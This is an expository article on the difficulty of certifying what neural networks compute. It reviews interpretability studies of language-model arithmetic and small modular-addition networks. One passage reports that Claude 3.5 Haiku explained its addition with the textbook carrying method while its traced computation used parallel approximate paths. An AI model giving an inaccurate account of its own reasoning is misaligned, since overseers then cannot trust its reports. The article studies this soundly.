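# Overlapping heuristics in neural networks and the difficulty of certifying what they compute

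## What it would mean to certify a learned computation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. To certify a network is to give an argument that others can check, called a certificate, showing that the network has a stated property over a stated set of inputs. Certificates are hard to produce, partly because a network often reaches its answer by adding up many overlapping partial rules instead of following the single procedure a programmer would have written.

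Certifying ordinary software is an old idea. Hoare argued in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (October 1969) that all the properties of a program can in principle be deduced from its text. His notation P {Q} R means that if P is true before program Q runs, R will be true when it finishes. One of his examples divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0, then repeatedly subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q while r is at least y. At the start x = r + y × q, because r is x and q is 0. Each pass lowers r by y and raises y × q by the same amount, so the equation still holds. The loop ends only when r is less than y. This proves, without running the program, that whenever it stops, q and r are the correct quotient and remainder for any x and y.

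Hoare spelled out the limits of the proof. It does not show that the program stops (if y is 0, it never does), and it relies on the compiler and machine behaving as the axioms require. Still, it differs in kind from the usual practice of programmers, who tried a reasonable variety of cases and then believed that the program would always work.

A trained network has no text of this kind. Training starts from random weights and a loss function, which measures how badly the network does on the examples. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each step is θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is the full list of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight and η is the size of the step. The computer repeats this many times. The formula does not specify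 carrying a digit or any other method, so training can produce any method that lowers the loss.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter can record every weight and every intermediate value in a network, so the obstacle is complexity, not opacity. Hoare's principle still holds in a sense, because the output on any input follows from the weights by arithmetic. But we lack a counterpart to x = r + y × q, a short statement that a person can carry through the whole computation.

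Aviation engineers have had trouble certifying neural networks because their software standards assume that each piece of code can be traced to a written requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement. Engineers usually check their testing by measuring what share of a program's structure the tests exercise. This check fails for neural networks because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test case can give 100% coverage.

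### The parts of a network

A neuron is one unit of a network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer uses the output of earlier layers. The language models in the studies of arithmetic are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a whole number. The model keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence, and every layer updates the list by adding to those numbers.

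Most layers of a transformer pair an attention module with a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions. In the prompt "86 + 78 =" it can bring what the model has computed at "86" and "78" to the equals sign, where the model must answer. The MLP works on each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the running list of numbers at that position and adds a fixed contribution back to the list, scaled by the neuron's activation. After the last layer, the model turns the list into logits, one score for each candidate answer, and picks the candidate with the highest score.

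*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how dozens of neurons can each raise the same logit a little, without any one of them determining the answer, because their contributions add up in one shared list. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour.

### A procedure and a bag of rules

Schoolchildren add 86 and 78 by carrying. Six and eight make fourteen, so they write 4 and carry 1. Eight, seven and one make sixteen, so they write 16 in front of the 4 and get 164. This always works because any two-digit number is ten times its first digit plus its second, and exchanging ten units for one extra ten leaves the total unchanged. The same reasoning covers numbers of any length. Carrying is an algorithm, which is a procedure with a short description that is correct for every input in its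 stated domain.

A heuristic is a simple learned rule that favours certain answers when the input matches some pattern, and it is often but not always right. Two examples for addition are "both operands are even, so the answer is even" and "the answer lies between 150 and 180." A neuron can follow the second rule without having the answer, by responding to roughly those pairs of operands whose sum falls in the range. A learned version of either rule may miss some of the cases it should cover. A bag of heuristics is a mechanism that answers by adding the effects of many such rules in no particular order.

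Suppose a toy network has four rules, each worth one point, and meets 86 + 78:

- both operands are even, so every even number gets a point;
- the answer lies between 150 and 180, so every number in that range gets a point;
- the last digits are 6 and 8, so every number ending in 4 gets a point;
- the answer lies between 158 and 170, so every number in that range gets a point.

The number 164 gets four points and no other number gets more than three, so the toy network answers correctly, even though none of its rules performs addition. If the last rule fails to respond to this pair, 154, 164 and 174 tie on three points, and the answer depends on whatever small effects remain. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found far more rules of this general sort behind the arithmetic of four language models.

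A bag of heuristics, as defined, doesn't have to make mistakes. With enough rules and wide enough margins, it could get every two-digit sum right, but a certifier would have no short argument that it does.

### Four claims about one network

A certificate for a network that adds two-digit numbers could assert any of four things, and people slide easily from one to another.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
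| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy on a stated distribution of inputs | It gets at least 99.7% of randomly drawn pairs right | Results on a random sample, with a margin of error |
| Correctness on every input in a stated set | It gets all 8,100 pairs right | A run on every input, or a proof |
| Mechanism | It adds by carrying | Interventions on its parts, and grounds for rejecting other explanations |
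| Good behaviour on inputs unlike the training data | It will also add three-digit numbers | Tests on such inputs, and a reason to expect the same method to work there |

A high average score doesn't rule out errors. If a tester draws 1,000 pairs at random and the network gets all of them right, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows about 24 errors among the 8,100 pairs. Those errors may lie close together, where one rule fails, and a user who often works with such pairs will see a much higher error rate than the tester did. The average can also be too high if the network trained on test examples. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate the score.

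We can prove whether a network adds two-digit numbers correctly by running it on all 8,100 pairs. Ten-digit numbers make about 8 × 10^19 pairs, which is too many to test, so a proof has to be an argument from the network's weights.

Correct answers on all 8,100 pairs would still not show how the network adds. A network that carries digits would pass, and so would one that combines many heuristics or one that stores a table of 8,100 answers. Barez and colleagues note that, in general, two models can match on every output and compute it in radically different ways. These three methods would differ on three-digit numbers. Carrying would still work, the table would have no entry, and the heuristics would produce whichever answer their combined outputs favoured. For 412 + 356, the toy network's parity rule still applies, and a rule about last digits might too. Together they would favour every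 number ending in 8, but neither would determine the hundreds digit.

A complete account of a network's mechanism would settle what it does on unfamiliar inputs, since the output follows from the weights. But researchers usually have only a description of some of the parts, tested on a particular set of prompts. A component that is inactive on two-digit sums may dominate on three-digit ones. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists the step from tested prompts to a general mechanism among the field's common gaps, and cites work in which a circuit that passed its ablation test proved brittle on a different distribution. A correct account of the mechanism can also sometimes give a certifier reason to expect failure.

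So a bag of heuristics can easily meet the first of these standards, but that doesn't establish whether it is correct on every input or how it behaves on new kinds of input. A bag that fails on 20 of the 8,100 pairs has an average accuracy of 99.75%. Nobody can tell from that figure alone which pairs fail, or what the network does with three-digit numbers.

The European aviation regulator's notion of "learning assurance" mixes different claims. As Bezzecchi and colleagues quote it, the developer must show that a trained component satisfies its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and has "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Developers will usually meet the first requirement by showing average performance, whereas the second extends to unfamiliar inputs, so evidence for one is poor evidence for the other. The regulator covers mechanism separately, under explainability,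 and expects additional safety measures where engineers cannot get full insight into a model.

### Testing a claim about mechanism

Most evidence about mechanism comes from interfering with a network while it runs. Ablation removes a part by overwriting its activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or a value from another input. Activation patching replaces the part's activation with its activation on a different, chosen input to measure its causal effect. A researcher might run a model on "12 + 31 =", store the activations, and then run "86 + 78 =" with one stored activation swapped in. If the logit for 164 falls and the logit for 43 rises, the part carried information that affects the answer. If neither logit changes, the part may be irrelevant, or other parts may have compensated for the change, as happens in living systems with degeneracy, where different structures have overlapping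 functions.

If removing a circuit makes the behaviour worse, that is evidence that the circuit is necessary. Evidence that it is sufficient comes from keeping the circuit, overwriting everything else, and finding the behaviour intact. Joshi and colleagues use "necessary" more strictly than most of the field. For them, it describes what would have happened on a particular input, so an average effect over a set of prompts does not establish it.

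Faithfulness puts a number on sufficiency. It is the share of the full network's performance that a circuit keeps when everything else is ablated. Nikankin and colleagues define it as

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any answer. NL(M) is its value when the whole network runs normally, NL(c) is its value when only circuit c runs normally and every other part is held at its average, and NL(∅) is its value when every part is held at its average.

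Take 86 + 78 again, with invented logits. In the whole network, 164 has the highest logit, 20, so NL(M) = 20/20 = 1. With everything ablated, 164 gets 9 and another number gets 18, so NL(∅) = 9/18 = 0.5. With only the circuit running, 164 gets 19.6 and 154 gets 20, so NL(c) = 19.6/20 = 0.98. Then F(c) = (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96.

That score is high, yet the circuit on its own answers 154. NL measures how close the right answer comes to being the circuit's top choice, and Nikankin and colleagues use it as a proxy for accuracy. Their own circuits averaged 0.96 over the four operations. That score alone can't rule out wrong answers. They also measured it only on prompts that the full model had answered correctly. This makes sense for studying how the model gets sums right, but it gives a certifier no information about the sums the model gets wrong.

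Faithfulness also depends on the baseline, which is the fully ablated network's score. If that score had been 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same circuit with the same outputs would have had a faithfulness of 0.8. A circuit that does worse than the ablated network has a faithfulness below zero. Barez and colleagues warn that a closely related recovery score can also rise far above 1 when the two runs it compares are nearly equal to begin with. A faithfulness figure therefore means little without the type of ablation, the prompts and the performance measure used to calculate it.

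Even a well-documented score describes only one circuit, and a different circuit might score as well. Papers often word their results more strongly. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported, which they attributed to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) is more critical. It uses the term "validation metric substitution" for reporting faithfulness or a similar score in support of a causal claim without stating the assumptions under which the evidence would single out one explanation. To go from measuring a circuit's score of 0.96 to claiming that the circuit is how the adding network adds, one also needs an argument that no other explanation fits the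 same measurements.

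## Reading the rules a language model uses for arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues have made the most detailed case that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, though other researchers have given quite different accounts of how models do similar sums. Their October 2024 study covered Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which have between 6 and 70 billion weights. They gave the models no extra training in arithmetic and no solved examples, to see what ordinary training on text produces. Each prompt was two numbers up to 300 with an operator and an equals sign. Given "226 − 68 =", for example, the model had to produce 158 as a single token in one pass through the network. They concentrated on Llama3-8B and repeated the main experiments on the other three models.

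### From the whole network to 200 neurons per layer

To find the parts that matter, the team ran "226 − 68 =" and patched in one component's activation from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They scored each patch by how far it moved the probabilities of the two answers:

E = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

P is a probability before the patch and P* is the same probability after it. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003. The fraction for 38 is then 2 and the fraction for 158 is 0.5, so E is 1.25. Tripling a tiny probability raises E more than cutting a large one by a third, which might have distorted the ranking of components. But the same components ranked highest when the team used logits instead of probabilities.

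In Llama3-8B, the first MLP processes each number separately and adds facts about it. One of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8. Attention heads, the units of an attention module that each move information on their own, then copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the equals sign, with a different head for each. The MLPs in the middle and late layers do the rest of the computation at that position. Six heads were enough for each of addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed twenty. Multiplication also had the lowest faithfulness, 0.90, compared with an average of 0.96.

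To find where the answer appears, the team next trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read some quantity from a network's activations. They trained one for every layer and position, each choosing among 1,000 possible answers. The probes could read the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward. This result would prove little alone, because a probe can find information that the model never uses, but it agrees with the earlier patching, which showed that the MLPs in those layers affect the answer.

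The team then narrowed the search by patching single neurons in those MLPs. For each operation, they kept the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, and held the others in those layers at their average values. Faithfulness stayed high with the remaining 3,200 neurons across 16 layers. About 45% of the important neurons for an operation were unique to it, so the team treated the four operations as four separate circuits at this level of detail.

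### What each neuron responds to

The team plotted each of these neurons' activations for every pair of operands on a square map, with one operand along each side. A neuron that responds only to the first operand produces bands parallel to one axis, and one that responds to the sum produces diagonal stripes. The team then multiplied the neuron's output by the matrix that turns the model's final list of numbers into logits, to see which answers' logits the neuron raises.

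A direct heuristic responds to both operands and raises the logits of answers that fit its pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, along with those of many wrong answers. An indirect heuristic responds to only one operand, so it can't identify the answer on its own. It often writes information for later layers to use.

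The team sorted the rules into five types. A neuron could respond to a range of values, to a remainder (for example, numbers that leave 2 when divided by 5), to a pattern of digits, or to two equal operands. The fifth type, used for division, covers neurons that make a small set of unrelated results more likely.

A program then matched neurons to rules. For example, if the rule "the result is divisible by 8" covers 5,000 subtraction prompts, the program compares them with the 5,000 prompts on which a neuron adds most to the correct answer's logit. The neuron counts as following the rule if at least 60% of the prompts are in both sets. For indirect heuristics, the program ranks prompts by the neuron's activation alone. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

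The 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. An unrelated neuron would overlap with "divisible by 8" on about one prompt in eight, so 60% is a strong match. It would overlap with "the first operand is even" on about half, so 60% is not far above chance. The program also tried many rules on each neuron, including remainders for eleven divisors and ranges of several lengths. The team set the threshold by estimating false matches by hand, because nobody has a list of the true rules to check against. The 91% is good evidence that most of the important neurons resemble simple rules, but a certifier can't conclude from it that a rule predicts its neuron's activation on any particular sum.

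### Removing the rules

If a neuron's label is right, removing the neuron should lower the model's accuracy on the sums that its rule covers. For each rule, the team set all the matching neurons to zero, then tested 100 prompts that the rule covered and 100 that it did not, all of which the model normally answered correctly. On average, accuracy fell further on the covered prompts, as the hypothesis predicts. But accuracy on those prompts fell by an average of only 29 points, from a starting accuracy of 95%.

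Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why removing one rule causes only a small fall in accuracy. First, some neurons have low recall, meaning that they don't activate on many of the prompts their rule covers. Second, the model uses several kinds of rule on every prompt, so the others still support the right answer when one is removed. Overlapping rules should have this second effect, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since the remaining rules can always explain a small fall.

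Their other knockout experiment deals with this by removing many rules together. For each prompt, they used the operands and the correct answer to list the rules that should apply. Zeroing the neurons that best matched those rules lowered accuracy far more than zeroing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, in the finished model and at every earlier stage of training the team tested.

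This is the best evidence in the study, because the labels were enough to predict which neurons a sum depends on, without the activations for that sum. But the comparison favors the labels, because neurons whose rules don't apply should be mostly inactive on the prompt, and removing inactive neurons does little harm whatever the mechanism is. So the experiment supports the labels better than it supports the further claim that the rules combine in no particular order.

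The team studied only prompts that the model answered correctly. This restriction matters little for Llama3-8B, which had an average accuracy of 95%. It matters more for Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which averaged 43% and 37%, and only 4% and 9% on subtraction. A circuit for GPT-J's subtraction therefore covers less than a tenth of the subtractions in the test.

People chose the types of rule after looking at the maps, so the program could not find a type that nobody had thought of. The 9% of neurons that matched no rule type still affect the answer, and their maps showed no pattern that the team could name. All four models also put several digits in one token. Llama3-8B, for example, receives 226 as one unit, whereas a child who adds by carrying works on separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model with a token for each digit might work differently.

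### Waves and clock faces

Fourier analysis rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of regular waves. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied it to the logits of the candidate answers, ordered from 0 to 520. A wave that repeats every 2 numbers can raise the logits of all the even answers, and one that repeats every 10 can raise those of all the answers with the right last digit. A wave hundreds of numbers long raises the logits of answers of roughly the right size. For "Put together 15 and 93", the sum of the five largest waves was enough to give 108 the highest value.

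The main experiments used GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. Further training on addition had brought its accuracy on unseen pairs of numbers to 99.74%. Zhou and colleagues filtered either the long waves or the short ones (those that repeat at least once every ten numbers or so) out of the attention modules, the MLPs or both.

| Modules filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
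| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs only | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

As expected, removing long waves from the MLPs usually left the last digit right but the answer off by 10, 50 or 100, while removing short waves from the attention modules left it off by less than 6. These error patterns are better evidence of what the waves do than a fall in accuracy, which almost any damage could cause. There is less evidence for models without the extra training. Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2 after giving them four solved examples, but they did the filtering on GPT-2-XL.

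Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went from waves to a procedure. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They propose that these models store a number a as a helix:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark fit the matrix C to the model's activations. The nine terms act like a ruler and four clock faces with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. To add 86 and 78 on the 10-mark face, the model would start at 6 and move 8 marks, which gives 4. On the 100-mark face, it would start at 86 and move 78 marks, which gives 64. The ruler then distinguishes 164 from 64. A network that stores positions as sines and cosines could make these turns with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name that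 comes from work on much smaller networks.

Patching experiments in GPT-J tested the helix. Copying the model's real activation for the first number into a run with a different first number raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer. Patching in the fitted helix instead raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial curve raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much harm as removing the activations altogether. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 appear to build a helix for the sum, which later MLPs turn into logits.

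But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which is the step that would make the process a clock. They have good evidence for its inputs and output, and a reasonable guess about how it works. The sum's helix also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods, and that Llama3.1-8B probably uses a modified version.

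### Digits and parallel paths

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that models work out each digit of the answer in a separate circuit. They gave three-digit addition and subtraction problems to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each neuron, they measured how well its activation separated prompts by the digits in one column. A neuron that responds similarly to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, but differently to other sums, probably handles 7 + 1 in the units column.

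The researchers then swapped the neurons for one digit column between two sums, such as 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. If the units neurons from 261 + 512 control only the last digit, putting them into the run on 347 + 231 should produce 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates were lower in Llama 3 70B, as low as 7.5% for tens in subtraction. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the selection threshold that worked best for each circuit.

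Baeumel and colleagues' main experiments left out all sums that need a carry, where adding each column separately can give the wrong answer. In a further test on Llama 3 8B, they copied the activations of the units neurons from 347 + 415, which carries a 1, into 347 + 231. The model's output shifted mostly toward 572, which has the new units digit and the old tens digit, and much less toward 582, which also includes the carry. So these neurons seem not to contain the carry. Something else in the model must handle it, but the researchers did not find what.

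In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. Because single neurons are often hard to interpret, they studied features, which are patterns of activity extracted by a separately trained model. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One combines "about 36" with "about 60" and favours sums near 92. The other combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and favours sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5.

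When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the textbook explanation of addition. Their trace of the computation showed the same features as before, so the explanation didn't describe the method Haiku had used. A certifier therefore can't use a model's description of its method as evidence of how it computes.

Some evidence about how models multiply comes from their outputs alone. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers of three to five digits, with a separate token for each digit. Both models got the first and last digits of the product right more than 95% of the time. On the longer problems, accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. In 27 × 38, the last digit of the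 product depends only on 7 × 8, and the leading digits of the two numbers narrow down the product's first digit. A middle digit depends on several products and their carries.

Deng and colleagues conclude that models greedily learn whichever shortcuts need the fewest digits. The pattern fits that conclusion well, but it is evidence about behaviour, and they did not trace the circuit that produces it. A model that had learned part of a real multiplication procedure might also do worst on the middle digits.

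### Which accounts can be true together

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds when the sum is even follows a remainder rule in the terms of Nikankin and colleagues, and contributes a wave that repeats every 2 numbers in the terms of Zhou and colleagues. It could get its input from the two-mark clock face of Kantamneni and Tegmark. Baeumel and colleagues found such a neuron in the units circuit of Llama 3 8B. They found another neuron, in the hundreds circuit, that responds to results from 900 to 999, which is both a range rule and a rule about the hundreds digit. They suggest that many heuristics are fragments of digit circuits, but they base this on a small set of neurons that they inspected by eye.

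Haiku's rough path also serves the same function as range rules and long waves, and its last-digit path serves the same function as remainder rules and short waves. A single network could store numbers on a helix, read them with neurons that each follow a crude rule, and group those neurons by digit.

Some of the claims conflict. A range rule for results from 150 to 180 spans three tens digits, so it can't belong wholly to a circuit for one digit. Range rules also handle carries automatically because they respond to the size of the whole result, whereas independent digit circuits need information about carries from elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues found that attention supplies much of the information about the last digit, but Nikankin and colleagues found that attention mostly fetches the operands and the MLPs compute the answer. GPT-2-XL's extra training may explain this difference, but neither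 group ran the same test on both models.

The circuits also differ in size. Nikankin and colleagues needed about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, while the digit circuits for addition in Llama 3 8B together included 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer. The two teams used different selection criteria. Patching finds neurons that change the answer, while the digit study picked neurons whose activity varies with the digits, and many of those may have little influence on the output. The study's swaps show that each group of neurons as a whole affects the corresponding digit, but not that most neurons in the group are needed.

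The most important dispute for a certifier is whether the rules form an unordered bag. If GPT-J first builds a helix for the sum and then reads the answer from it, the helix is an intermediate result that a certifier can check, like the remainder and quotient in Hoare's division program. A strictly unordered bag has no such intermediate result, though indirect heuristics already imply some order because later layers must use their outputs. The evidence for a helix of the sum is strongest in GPT-J and weaker in Llama3.1-8B, while the heuristics account is most detailed for the closely related Llama3-8B, so each account may be right about the model its supporters studied most closely.

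Even results for the same model are hard to compare. Nikankin and colleagues tested GPT-J with bare prompts and numbers up to 300, and it got 23% of additions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99 and told it to output only a number, and it got 80.5% right. Both teams then analysed the sums it got right, so they were explaining success on quite different sets of problems.

### Symbols, words and code

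People rarely give a model a bare calculation, so a certificate based on "226 − 68 =" would be of little use if word problems used different neurons. In July 2026, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this on Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* They wrote the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The format affects the result, since Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words.

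The three formats shared a core of important neurons, with the most overlap among the top 50 to 100 per layer. Leaving 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer active while fixing the other late MLP neurons at their average activations kept faithfulness on addition and subtraction close to the full model's. Removing the shared neurons did far more harm than removing random ones.

For calculations that the model got right as code or words but wrong as symbols, the team then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that such failures come from the state of a shared circuit, since copying would not have worked if each format had its own circuit. That seems right, but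 the copied activations come from late layers of a run in which the model had already worked out the answer, so copying them may do little more than supply that answer. The result shows that the failed run could still have output the right number, but it doesn't explain why its own neurons were in the wrong state.

The rule families that a neuron matched varied more between formats than the set of important neurons did. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B matched exactly the same families in all three formats, ranging from 54% for addition to 20% for multiplication. Exact agreement is a strict test because a neuron can match several families. A more lenient measure, the number of families a neuron matched in all three formats divided by the number it matched in any, averaged 0.64. A certifier could reasonably expect the same neurons to matter in a word problem, but would have to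 check again what they respond to.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses its addition features outside explicit arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in an academic citation, where the model was predicting the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting from the journal's founding gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

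### Newer models and written working

The newest models in these experiments came out in 2024. All except Haiku have public weights, and most were not trained to follow instructions. Naganna and colleagues say they did not test instruction-tuned models or multi-step reasoning. The neuron-level findings therefore apply to models well behind the current frontier and do not establish that a frontier model adds in the same way.

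These circuits also compute an answer in one pass, while a current model can write out its working first. Deng and colleagues compared different ways of splitting a problem into written steps and found that models did best with the steps whose digits were easiest to predict. That fits a preference for simple rules, but the study didn't look inside the models, so it doesn't identify the parts that carry out each step.

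Having a model write out its working could change what a tester must certify. Haiku described carrying only after it had answered, so the description could not have affected the answer. When a model writes a carried 1 before the next digit, that 1 becomes part of its input and can affect what follows. Such a model might follow the schoolbook algorithm in its written steps while using a bag of heuristics for each one-digit sum. There are only 200 of these sums, counting each with and without a carried 1, so a tester could run every one in a fixed prompt. The tester would still have to show that the model relies on the steps it writes, and that it gets the one-digit sums right within a long calculation as well as alone. The circuit studies described here did not test either of these.

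## Reading the method a small network uses for modular addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark took the Clock from research on much smaller networks that learned only modular addition. Researchers have examined those networks far more closely than GPT-J but still disagree about how many methods the networks use.

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, called the modulus. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. With a modulus of p, the network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and must choose the answer c, the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

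The task became a standard test case partly because small networks learn it in an odd way, known as grokking, in which they get their training pairs right early on but become accurate on unseen pairs only much later. Google PAIR, a research group, calls modular addition "the fruit fly of grokking". Researchers can also check every input. A modulus of 59 allows only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs, so they don't have to estimate accuracy from a sample. Short exact methods for the task also exist, which gives researchers some idea of what to look for.

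### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer added modulo 113 after training on 30% of the pairs. Its embedding, the list of numbers that the network assigns to each input, placed the inputs on five circles, with frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On each circle, the number a sat at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113, and the network stored that angle as cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a). The attention and MLP layers then computed the sine and cosine of the summed angle, w_k(a + b), using the standard identities for cos(x + y) and sin(x + y), which multiply sines and cosines of the separate angles.

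The last step compared the summed angle with the angle of every candidate answer:

logit(c) = Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Here α_k is the weight of circle k. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Later papers call this method the Clock.

One circle would be enough in principle, but the right answer would beat the others by only a tiny margin. Suppose p = 59 and the only circle has k = 17. The right answer scores 1, and the answers next to it on the circle score cos(2π/59), or 0.994. If the network adds circles with k = 3 and k = 44 at equal weight, the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores only 1.94, because numbers close together on one circle are usually far apart on another.

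Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the real logits with the formula's lowered the network's loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10^−7 to 4.7 × 10^−8, so the part that the formula missed was slightly harmful. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. They also found the summed angles in the MLP's output, where the predicted waves accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in each direction they checked. It is less clear which parts of the network do the multiplication in those identities, and the later dispute began over this question.

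### Averaging instead

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed all the attention weights at the same value, so attention could add the two embeddings but not multiply them. The second network still learned the task.

Adding two points on a circle gives, apart from a factor of 2, the point midway between them. Its coordinates are

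½(cos w_k a + cos w_k b) = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · cos(w_k(a + b)/2)

½(sin w_k a + sin w_k b) = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · sin(w_k(a + b)/2)

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the sum of the two angles, so all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line. The lines for different answers divide the disc into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza.

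The network still has to turn half the angle into the whole angle. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from its neurons. These are ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so a pair of them with opposite inputs adds up to an absolute value. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, with an error of at most about 0.17. Setting t to w_k(a + b)/2 and multiplying by the midpoint's distance from the centre gives

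|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · (|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b))

A similar combination, rotated by 45 degrees, supplies the sine. Comparing the result with each candidate answer, as the Clock does, produces

logit(c) ≈ |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Real networks do this less neatly. Zhong and colleagues read the weights of a related network directly. One of its circles had 44 neurons, and their weighted sum closely followed the doubled angle.

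The extra factor is the method's weakness. It equals 1 when a = b and shrinks as the two numbers move toward opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish them, although their sums are 8 and 10. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are so nearly opposite that the circle contributes almost nothing.

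### Tests that separate the two methods

The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings of a and b, so the same small change to either embedding has the same effect on each logit. The Clock multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. Zhong and colleagues measured how similar the two effects were, on a scale where 100% means they always point in the same direction. The network with fixed attention scored 99.37% and the ordinary network scored 33.36%.

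In the Pizza algorithm, the factor should make the logit of the correct answer depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues also tested this, dividing the variation in that logit among pairs with the same difference by its variation among all pairs. This ratio, which they call distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the difference explains almost all the variation. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

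They then isolated single circles by keeping only the two dimensions of the embedding that contain one circle. With one circle left, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. This is better evidence than a close fit to a curve, because the pairs that the formula predicted would fail did fail.

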